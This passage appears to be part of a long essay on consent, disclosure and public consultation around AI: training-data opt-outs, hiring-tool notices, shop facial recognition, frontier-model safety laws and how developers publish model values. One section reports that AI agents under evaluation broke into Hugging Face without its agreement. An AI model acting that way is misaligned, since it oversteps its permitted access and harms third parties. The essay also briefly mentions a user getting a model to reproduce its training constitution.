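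Italy's regulator tried to reach people who had no dealings with OpenAI. It blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and in April it set conditions for resuming the service. One was a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online to tell people that OpenAI had probably used their data for training. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025.

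This campaign is a much more serious attempt at public disclosure than a page on the company's website, because someone who has never used ChatGPT may still listen to the radio, and a regulator can ask for evidence of how many people heard the message. But it came after the training, too late to offer anyone a choice about the existing model. People could still learn from it how to object to later uses or ask for corrections, and it might have embarrassed the company into behaving better. Even if a campaign reached most Italians, they still wouldn't know whether the training data included anything about them.

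### A law that isn't finished

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR, as part of a package of changes to digital rules called the Digital Omnibus. The part of the package that changes the AI Act passed when the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). As of the end of 2026, the part about personal data is still a proposal.

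The EU member states agreed their position on the proposal on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Many already do, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should decide its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate with the Commission, and any line could change. In early October the opposing groups in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

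noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" that would automatically make almost any use of data for AI lawful. This probably goes too far. On Cornelißen's account the text refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which still involves weighing the company's interest against people's rights. But noyb makes a more specific criticism that deserves attention. The Commission's draft had included an unconditional right to object. According to noyb, the Council instead refers to the GDPR's existing right, which requires reasons. If noyb is correct, the law would guarantee people less than Meta gave them voluntarily.

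If the proposal passes, developers will have the kind of legislative backing that Holmes's argument calls for, though only when they answer Europeans.

### The case for the opt-out and the case against

Defenders of opt-outs usually begin by arguing that a model needs a great deal of ordinary writing to work well in a smaller language or understand local customs. If a developer used only posts from people who had said yes, it would get far less material, and much of it would come from the kind of people who respond to such requests. They add that each person gives up very little, because the posts are already public, one account hardly affects the model, and anyone who minds can opt out by filling in a form. Those who object can still use Meta's AI, so they share whatever benefit the training brings.

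Realistic alternatives may also be worse for users. Freshfields observes that many companies put personal data into training sets without offering people a chance to object. Even Pesch, who thinks the Cologne judgment is badly flawed, says that Meta's announcement and form gave users more control than its rivals did. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets by default. If a rule punished Meta for announcing its plan while companies that said nothing escaped attention, developers would learn not to announce theirs.

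If the effect on each person really is tiny and the benefit large, that would be a reason to include people who never heard of the plan, with the opt-out protecting the minority who strongly object. This argument is respectable, resembles the one for opt-out organ donation, and does not depend on what users' silence meant. But its strength depends on claims about harm, benefit and necessity that come from the developer.

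The case against letting disclosure stand in for consent is strongest here. Meta chose the date, wrote the notice, assessed its own need for the data and expected to profit from the result. It could reach every account holder directly and could have shown each of them a yes-or-no question. If too few people had agreed, it would have had evidence for its claim about scale. It reportedly refused even a short delay. The public benefit is also hard to verify in advance. Hense and Wagner argue that nobody can tell whether a general-purpose model will benefit society until they know what people will use it for, and that companies take the data for free and sell the products. The use of years-old posts and relatives' photographs, and the permanence of training, strengthen the objection because in each case the opt-out gives the least protection to people who had no real chance to use it.

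Asking for consent wouldn't solve everything either. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks, and whose synthetic voice then endorses a politician. The actor couldn't have foreseen the endorsement when agreeing to the recordings' use. An opt-in gives people more control over whether a developer uses their data, but little over what the model does afterwards.

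Despite their criticism, Hense and Wagner would let a developer train on personal data without every adult's consent if it first proved that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, told people about the specific risks, and took technical steps to stop the model from reproducing their data or identifying them. Everyone, including people without accounts, would have an unconditional right to object and a reasonable time to use it. The developer would have to treat silence as refusal only for children's data.

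## Deploying AI among people who cannot refuse it

AI software can reject a person's job application even if they have kept every post and photograph out of a training set. A shop's camera can compare their face with a list of known offenders, and they have to live with whatever advanced models do to the economy or to computer security. They often can't refuse any of this, or can refuse only by giving up something they need. A notice is then useful to them only if they can act on it.

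### Telling a job applicant

The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

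Even then, applicants may not learn much. The organisation has to inform people that they are subject to the system, but the legal article doesn't specify when, and it gives them no right to be judged in some other way. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader duty to explain the system's purpose and the types of decision involved. That would be more useful, but the legal article doesn't mention the purpose or the types of decision.

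Disclosure helps existing employees more than it helps job applicants. Before using the system, an employer must tell its employees and their representatives, which gives a union the chance to bargain over a monitoring tool in advance. An applicant who learns that software will read their CV can only withdraw it.

The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Deployer obligations* by the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR. The notice helps people use this right, because those who don't know that software was involved won't think to ask what it did.

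People affected by an AI decision also need a rule that the decision might have broken. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled a case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. According to the agency's complaint, one rejected applicant applied again with a more recent date of birth and was offered an interview. A notice that software was screening people by age would have made the second application unnecessary, but the discovery was useful only because the law prohibits age discrimination.

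### 391 employers in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) already requires notices of this kind. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or staff must notify those who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand. The employer must also have an independent auditor test every year whether the tool's results differ by sex or race, and publish a summary of the findings. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

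An applicant may get no time to think, despite the ten business days' notice. Under *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers can post one general notice on the jobs page of their website, and the ten days run from that posting, whenever a particular job appears. An employer that posted its notice last year can therefore run the tool on an application the day it arrives.

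Candidates may also request a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this a right to "opt out", which overstates it. Employers don't have to offer an alternative unless some other law requires one, for example because of a disability, so other candidates may have no way to avoid the AI tool except by not applying for the job.

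In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the notices and audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12, or 4%, had posted a notice.

The other 96% were not necessarily breaking the law. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emails to applicants. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. More importantly, the law applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other considerations. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one of them would owe applicants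 a notice. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said it didn't.

The study calls this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided it is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

Applicants who did find an audit would have got little help from it in deciding whether to apply. The researchers collected 13 different reports, and none explained its results well enough. The results were also suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion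 study that many tools on the market fail this test. Some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

It may make sense for a company to withhold a bad result. The study puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more. A duty to publish can therefore inform applicants mainly about the tools that passed.

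One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but, because of the law, had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so applicants there benefited without having to read anything.

Enforcement has been poor. The New York State Comptroller audited the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

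This matters because the city mostly waits for complaints. It asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which someone who never got a notice is unlikely to know. A complaint about a missing notice is also separate from a complaint about bias, since the law requires no particular action after a bad audit result and the DCWP passes discrimination claims to a different agency. Illinois covers both notice and bias in its human rights law, which since January 2026 has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions and has forbidden discriminatory uses of it, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI Employment Decisions* (2026).

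Disclosure is therefore useful to applicants mainly because it can help them contest a decision. New York's version has so far done little to help them do that.

### A sign at the door of a hardware shop

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition in 62 of its stores at times between 2018 and 2021 to try to stop violence and theft by repeat offenders. The cameras had to scan everyone else too, though the system kept most people's data for only milliseconds.

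Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in 2024. The Commissioner found that customers hadn't consented and didn't know the shops were collecting their biometric data, because the signs were unclear and sometimes missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision and partly succeeded on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*).

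The sign at the door, which read "video surveillance, which may include facial recognition, is utilised", did not win the case. The Tribunal held that "may" did not tell customers that the shop actually was scanning their faces. According to the National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026), the sign also failed to explain why the shop scanned them, and the company's online privacy policy mentioned cameras without describing the facial recognition.

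Bunnings won because the Tribunal found its scanning necessary. Australian law normally requires consent before a company collects biometric data, but it has exceptions. The regulator, the OAIC, lists the three questions that decided whether one applied: whether the technology was a suitable and effective response to repeat offenders, whether less intrusive methods were available, and whether its use was proportionate. The Tribunal accepted that staff faced serious violence in very large shops full of potential weapons such as axes and drills, and that the company had limited what data it kept. The Commissioner notes in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision* that the Tribunal still called the scanning a significant intrusion.

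Bunnings didn't need its customers' consent to use facial recognition, but it still had to tell them about it. The Tribunal directed it to take reasonable steps to do so, according to iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed*. A company must both justify the scanning and notify people of it, so the case doesn't permit a company to start scanning just because it has put up a sign.

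Consent could hardly have worked here. A man banned from the shop for threatening staff with a screwdriver would refuse, and an opt-out would exempt the people the system is meant to catch. The case is a little like an emergency medical trial, where consent is also impractical, but an ethics board approves such a trial before it starts. Bunnings made the decision itself, without a formal risk assessment, based on what the Tribunal called "random enquiries and actions". The final independent judgment came more than four years after the period it covered.

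A clear sign would benefit shoppers by letting them leave and buy a drill somewhere else. On Raz's definition, someone who read and understood the sign before walking in might have consented. But shoppers would read it only after driving to the shop, which may be the only one in town. Avoiding the technology also gets harder as it spreads. The Commissioner ruled against another retailer, Kmart, in August 2025, and the Tribunal will hear that case in early 2027. If most large shops can lawfully scan faces and choose to do so, shoppers may have nowhere else to go, even if every sign is accurate.

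The Commissioner has told retailers to treat the Bunnings decision as a case study, not as permission to use facial recognition. The share of Australians who thought the technology was one of the biggest privacy risks they faced rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Shops could not have detected this concern by counting the customers who walked past their signs.

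The EU has a comparable rule for systems that use biometric data to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories. Since August 2026, organisations that use these systems have had to inform the people exposed to them, unless the law authorises the system for dealing with crime. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that they may use a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement, as long as it is clear. Someone who recognises the icon learns that a camera is being used to infer their mood, but may not learn how the result is used. The rule also doesn't let them refuse the analysis while they stay.

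### What the public can read about advanced models

Nobody can avoid the effects of the most powerful AI models by choosing not to use them. A person who never uses one can still lose work to it, or have their bank attacked by someone using one. California and the EU have responded by requiring developers to write down how they manage the risks.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, in the words of CalMatters' *SB 53*, explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what they will do about those risks and how they protect their models from theft. They must also publish a transparency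 report when they release a new model.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

| Document | Who gets it | What an outsider can do with it |
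|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Everyone | Compare it with what the company does |
| California: transparency report on a new model | Everyone | Check it against the framework |
| California: assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | The state | Nothing directly |
| EU: summary of training data | Everyone | Look for a familiar source |
| EU: safety framework and model report under the Code | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases | Read the summary, if there is one |

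People who dislike a company's published framework, wherever they live, have no formal way to refuse it, no set period for objecting and no right to a reply. They can point out that the company has broken its own rules, and in California this has some force because a large developer that fails to follow its published framework violates the law. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the penalties that the Attorney General can seek at up to $1 million per violation. Publication therefore turns a company policy into a commitment that the state can enforce. The law also lets whistleblowers sue if the company retaliates against them, and lets members of the public report serious incidents to the state.

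These powers have limits. The company writes the framework, and no official has to approve it before the company releases a model. The company can loosen the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons. It can also black out trade secrets and security details. A million dollars is not much to a company with revenue of $500 million, let alone several billion. Members of the public who think they have been harmed can't sue under this law, so one official holds almost all the power to impose consequences.

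The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, as something like a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A slow loss of jobs or the decline of local newspapers wouldn't count, so an excellent framework could still omit most of what worries its readers.

### When the harm comes from a test

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

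Published documents could have done little to help Hugging Face here. Companies must publish a transparency report when they release a model, but this harm happened during testing. Hugging Face might have learned from a framework that tests can go wrong, but not that it should expect an attack that month. California requires large developers to consider catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but they send these assessments to the state (ZwillGen, 2025), so other companies that might be affected don't see them.

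Scrutiny afterwards was more useful. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done. Three people who know what to look for and can ask questions on site will probably learn more than the public would from a company's web page. But they needed OpenAI's permission to be there, and OpenAI could redact parts of the report. METR partly addressed the second problem by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

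The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. This seems a better use of disclosure than another public framework, but someone would have to make it compulsory, because a company could refuse next time.

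### "Strong public buy-in"

Some people think the most dangerous kind of AI needs far more than scrutiny. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and controllably. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible.

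One person's objection doesn't block buy-in, so the demand for it avoids Hansson's worry about a society in which everyone has a veto. But the statement gives no test for whether the public has bought in. The test could be a referendum, a law passed by an elected parliament or a run of favourable polls, and these could easily give different results.

Polls from around that time were not favourable. The institute's autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults found that 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and few people had thought much about superintelligence before the survey. The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign for restrictions, asked a milder question in June 2025. Half of American adults were more concerned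 than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

People can be concerned about AI and still want more of it, and neither survey asked them to weigh a delay against benefits that might arrive sooner, such as a cancer drug. Even very favorable polls wouldn't amount to consent, and polls are better at refuting a claim than establishing one. A company has to explain the 64% if it says the public has accepted the race to superintelligence because people have known about it for years and nobody has stopped it.

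Using AI every day doesn't amount to agreeing to whatever a company builds next, even if the company argues that this use shows what people really think. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed, at most, to use a chatbot. Similarly, people who buy electricity haven't agreed to a reactor at the end of their road.

### Cars and power stations

Most people think a reactor can legitimately be built without the consent of everyone it affects. Roads also open without every pedestrian's consent. Society accepts cars and power stations because the law sets safety standards, courts can make those responsible pay for damage, and voters can replace the people who make the rules. Defenders of AI deployment can reasonably ask why AI should need individual consent when cars and power stations don't.

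They can also point to places where the same supports already work. Discrimination law covers a biased hiring tool whether or not anyone has posted a notice. Australia enforced its privacy law against Bunnings. Elected legislators passed both the AI Act and SB 53. Cars were on the road well before most countries required driving tests or seat belts, so it would be odd to demand a complete set of AI laws from the start.

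Critics reply that each support is weaker for AI, and most of the evidence favours them. The operator of a US nuclear power station needs a licence before switching it on, whereas an AI developer under SB 53 publishes its own framework and proceeds. Europe's duty to inform job applicants has been delayed by 16 months, and New York's regulator missed most of the problems that auditors found in the same documents.

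Liability has a different weakness. Ferrigno and colleagues think it is hard to dispute in principle but can be problematic in practice, because AI is so complex and pervasive. US nuclear operators must carry accident insurance, and a person hit by a car can usually sue the driver. A translator whose income has halved since 2023 has nobody to sue and may not have a legal claim.

Holmes relied on elections in the Denver tax case, but they do little for people who can't vote in them. Californians have some power over the state's Attorney General, but most people who will live with the effects of models built in California aren't Californians. Like the families in the asbestos case, many also can't know yet what those effects will be.

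For hiring tools and shop cameras, the comparison with cars is still fair. The harms are serious but limited, the relevant laws mostly exist, and a city can fix a hotline. The comparison is much less convincing for the most advanced models. Societies made cars safer by learning from many accidents, none of which threatened more than a few people. If the people who signed the superintelligence statement are right about the danger, nobody may get to learn from the first big accident, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

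Disclosure can't create those safeguards, but it can make existing ones work better. An applicant who knows about the software can contest its decision, if an agency will take the complaint. A shopper who knows about the cameras can avoid them, if another shop has none. People exposed to advanced models can do neither, so disclosure helps them only if someone outside the company has enough access to find a problem and enough authority to make the company stop.

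## Publishing and consulting on the values given to AI systems

A developer cannot exempt one person from the values it trains into a model, because the same model answers everyone. By contrast, a developer can leave one person's posts out of a training set, and an employer can read one applicant's CV without using software.

Suppose a man with a terminal illness asks a chatbot about assisted dying. One of his daughters wants it to explain the law where he lives. The other wants it to talk about pain relief, and would rather it refused to answer than helped him plan. The developer can't satisfy both daughters or stay neutral, since even a refusal would favor the second. Neither daughter can opt out of the developer's choice, because neither is using the chatbot.

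Their disagreement also makes objections harder to use, because a count of complaints doesn't tell the developer which way to change the model.

### What three developers publish

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, on 8 May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) says that people should be able to "understand and discuss" the choices involved. OpenAI also asked for comments, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. But the draft partly reflected documents OpenAI already used, so people were commenting on a practice that had already begun.

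According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a later version of the document incorporated feedback on the first, along with lessons from research and from models in use, so it is hard to judge how much the public influenced the changes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a "public reference point", and it is useful as one. Someone who gets a strange answer from ChatGPT can check whether OpenAI intended it, and so decide whether to complain about a fault or a policy.

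Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the text is part of the training data and that Claude models also use it to write further training material, such as simulated chats where its guidelines apply. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, contrasts that list with the new 79-page document, which gives reasons for much of its guidance.

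Anthropic sought comments on Claude's constitution from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models, according to The Decoder. The general public had no chance to comment before Anthropic used the text in training. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained the model on it. Customers can now tell Anthropic when a response departs from the constitution, which helps the company make Claude follow the text but doesn't help customers who think the text is wrong.

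The law professor Yuval Shany objects that Anthropic assumed, without explaining why, that most people wouldn't want the details (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). He argues that if Anthropic thought the document was too hard for them, it should have written a version they could use. Manson and O'Neill would presumably agree, since they distinguish communicating with people from merely disclosing something to them.

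Of the three companies, only Microsoft let the public object to its code of conduct before training any model on it. It published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 and gave the public six weeks to comment. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported that Microsoft hadn't yet used it in training, and a revised version is meant to guide the company's models from 2027.

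Some of the draft's rules clearly need outside comment. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft forbids models to write exploit code, which attacks a flaw in software. People whose job is to test their employers' systems write such code every day, and they may know better than Microsoft how a complete ban would affect their work. The consultation closed in late October, and by early December Microsoft had apparently not published a revised code or a reply to the comments, so it is too early to tell whether the comments changed its position.

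### Rules for a chatbot, by vote

Publishing a text attracts comments from people who already follow AI. Two companies have instead each recruited about a thousand people and asked them what they wanted.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the first of these experiments in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The participants were American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, and cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave. Each statement received about 34 votes on average, and a typical participant judged only around 3% of the statements.

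Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. Leaving out a small correction for statements with few votes, the score for a statement is

*score* = *p*₁ × *p*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that agree with it. If 65% of both groups agree, the score is 0.42. Now suppose that one group makes up nine tenths of the participants and 95% of it agrees with another statement, but only 40% of the smaller group does. The second statement has nearly 90% support overall, yet it scores 0.38 and ranks lower.

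This is a defensible way to stop a large group from outvoting a small one, but simple majority rule could have produced a different constitution from the same votes. The researchers chose the method, and most participants had probably never thought about it.

Favouring consensus also removes the subjects people disagree about most. Participants proposed that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement made it into the public constitution. A model still has to answer questions where these values conflict, such as those about vaccine mandates, and if its constitution does not say which comes first, it will answer according to whatever else it learned in training.

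The researchers then had to rewrite the surviving statements, because people had typically written that the AI "should" do something, while Anthropic's training method used instructions for choosing between two responses. They merged similar ideas and turned them into sentences beginning "Choose the response that". During training, an AI judge compared pairs of responses using these principles, and the model learned to produce the kind the judge preferred. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on a constitution written by Anthropic's staff.

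About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on the public's version was as good as the other model at language and maths, and as helpful and harmless. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused.

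So public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. The experiment had only a small effect on Anthropic's products, though. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

### A thousand people in 19 countries

OpenAI's larger exercise, described in its *Collective alignment* (2025), recruited about a thousand people who lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but could explain their answers in their own language.

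Each participant received 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer, all without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Spec, and compared the two rankings.

People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing the four responses in pairs, a random ranking would match the participant's order for about half the pairs, so 80% is well above chance but means that about one pair in five was ordered differently. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

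The 80% figure also depends on which model did the ranking. The main results used GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had already trained on data about human preferences. The company acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than from the document, since a sentence such as "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

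OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In the second, a model drafted the changes and tested which made the ranker agree more with the participants. The second method is much faster but missed some things. In one conversation, it missed what the researcher had realised, that participants would want the AI to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

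OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. This review was reasonable because OpenAI had to consider dangers that nobody could see by ranking four answers. For example, a permissive rule on political content could enable targeted persuasion on a huge scale. OpenAI also did more than most companies by publishing its reasons and releasing the data so that others could check its work.

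Still, OpenAI never asked participants whether they supported the rules it had derived from their answers. It lists this among the study's limits and warns that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. It reported changes to the document, but no comparison of models trained before and after them.

The choice of participants matters too. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected the opinions of 1,500 people from 75 countries on conversations with 21 AI models. The models' rankings depended partly on who was in the sample. An English-reading sample can't represent the many people who use AI in another language, however carefully a company balances it by age and sex.

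People might also answer differently after hearing the arguments. In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to have 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, discuss chatbots in small groups and put questions to experts. This takes more time than ranking answers alone at home, but it lets people weigh one principle against another, which OpenAI's participants couldn't do.

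### How a US agency makes a rule

American federal agencies have consulted the public on general rules since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency usually has to publish its proposal, let anyone comment in writing, consider the comments, and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments. If the final rule differs so much from the proposal that people couldn't have anticipated it, the agency may have to start again.

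Anyone the rule harms can then usually ask a court to review it. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court reviewed the highway safety agency's decision to cancel a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install belts that people could detach. The Court found that the agency hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags instead, and sent the decision back.

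| Step | Federal agency | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a proposal before the rule takes effect | Usually required | Partly; the first draft reflected existing practice | No | Yes |
| Lets anyone comment | Yes | Yes | Selected experts beforehand, anyone afterwards | Yes, for six weeks |
| Answers significant comments | Required | For some proposals in 2025 | Explains its values, but not its response to comments | Not by early December 2026 |
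| Has to satisfy a court | Yes | No | No | No |

A developer could add the third step now by publishing the comments, grouping similar ones and explaining why it accepted or rejected each main argument. This would take some staff time, but a security tester who had objected to Microsoft's ban on exploit code, for example, would at least learn whether anybody had understood the objection.

An AI developer can't give itself a court, but it could let an outside body send the document setting out its AI's values back for revision. Meta's Oversight Board has only some of the power this would require. It can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts but can only advise on its policies. A developer would need to let a board make binding decisions about policy as well.

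The American procedure has faults that companies shouldn't copy. It is slow, and businesses submit a large share of the comments on many rules because they can pay people to write them. It is also easy to flood with fake comments. The telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student.

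Agencies are supposed to read comments for arguments and information, not count them as votes, so fake comments matter less than they otherwise would. One engineer's comment pointing out a mistake can be more useful than a million identical letters. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't announce that most comments on its code were favourable.

Agencies and AI companies differ more fundamentally in where their authority comes from, and better procedure can't change that. An agency makes rules because Congress gave it the job, and consultation controls how it uses that authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft decide how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying because they built the model, though nobody gave them that job.

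### Who is entitled to a say

One answer is that everybody affected should have a say. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends a version of this in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the problem that people can't vote on who gets to vote without already having a list of voters. Including everyone whose interests the decision affects seems a natural solution, but who is affected may depend on what the voters decide. Suppose Britain votes on whether to give 5% of its national income to its former African colonies. If the proposal passes, it greatly affects people there, but if it fails, one could say that it didn't affect them, so they had no right to vote on it.

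Goodin thinks this is absurd and concludes that everyone who *might* be affected should be included. That would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He accepts this as an ideal and suggests that where it isn't achievable, groups should face limits on what they may do to outsiders, or pay compensation.

For a model with users in most countries, the ideal would require a worldwide vote. Even OpenAI's sample is tiny by that standard, and Anthropic's included only Americans. Goodin's alternative may be more useful. A developer that can't give everyone a say could impose fewer of its own answers, for instance by having its model set out several positions on assisted dying without recommending one. The daughter who wanted the model to refuse would object to that too, but she would have less reason to accuse the company of taking sides.

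A common objection to Goodin is that someone slightly affected shouldn't have as much influence as someone whose livelihood is at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving people power in proportion to what they stand to lose or gain. This seems fairer, but someone has to measure the stakes, and a company has an interest in the result.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He thinks that developers shouldn't look for the true moral theory, since people will go on disputing which one it is. They should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse. He considers three ways of finding them:

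- looking for values that most moral traditions already share, such as human rights;
- asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society;
- combining people's actual views, by voting or discussion.

The first two don't require a developer to consult anybody. Anthropic's use of the Universal Declaration in 2023 was close to the first. This approach works well for torture and slavery, but supporters of human rights disagree about assisted dying, some citing the right to life and others the right to choose. The second is open to Dworkin's objection that people aren't bound by an agreement they never made. The third requires a rule for combining views, and the choice of rule can change the result, as the Polis scores showed.

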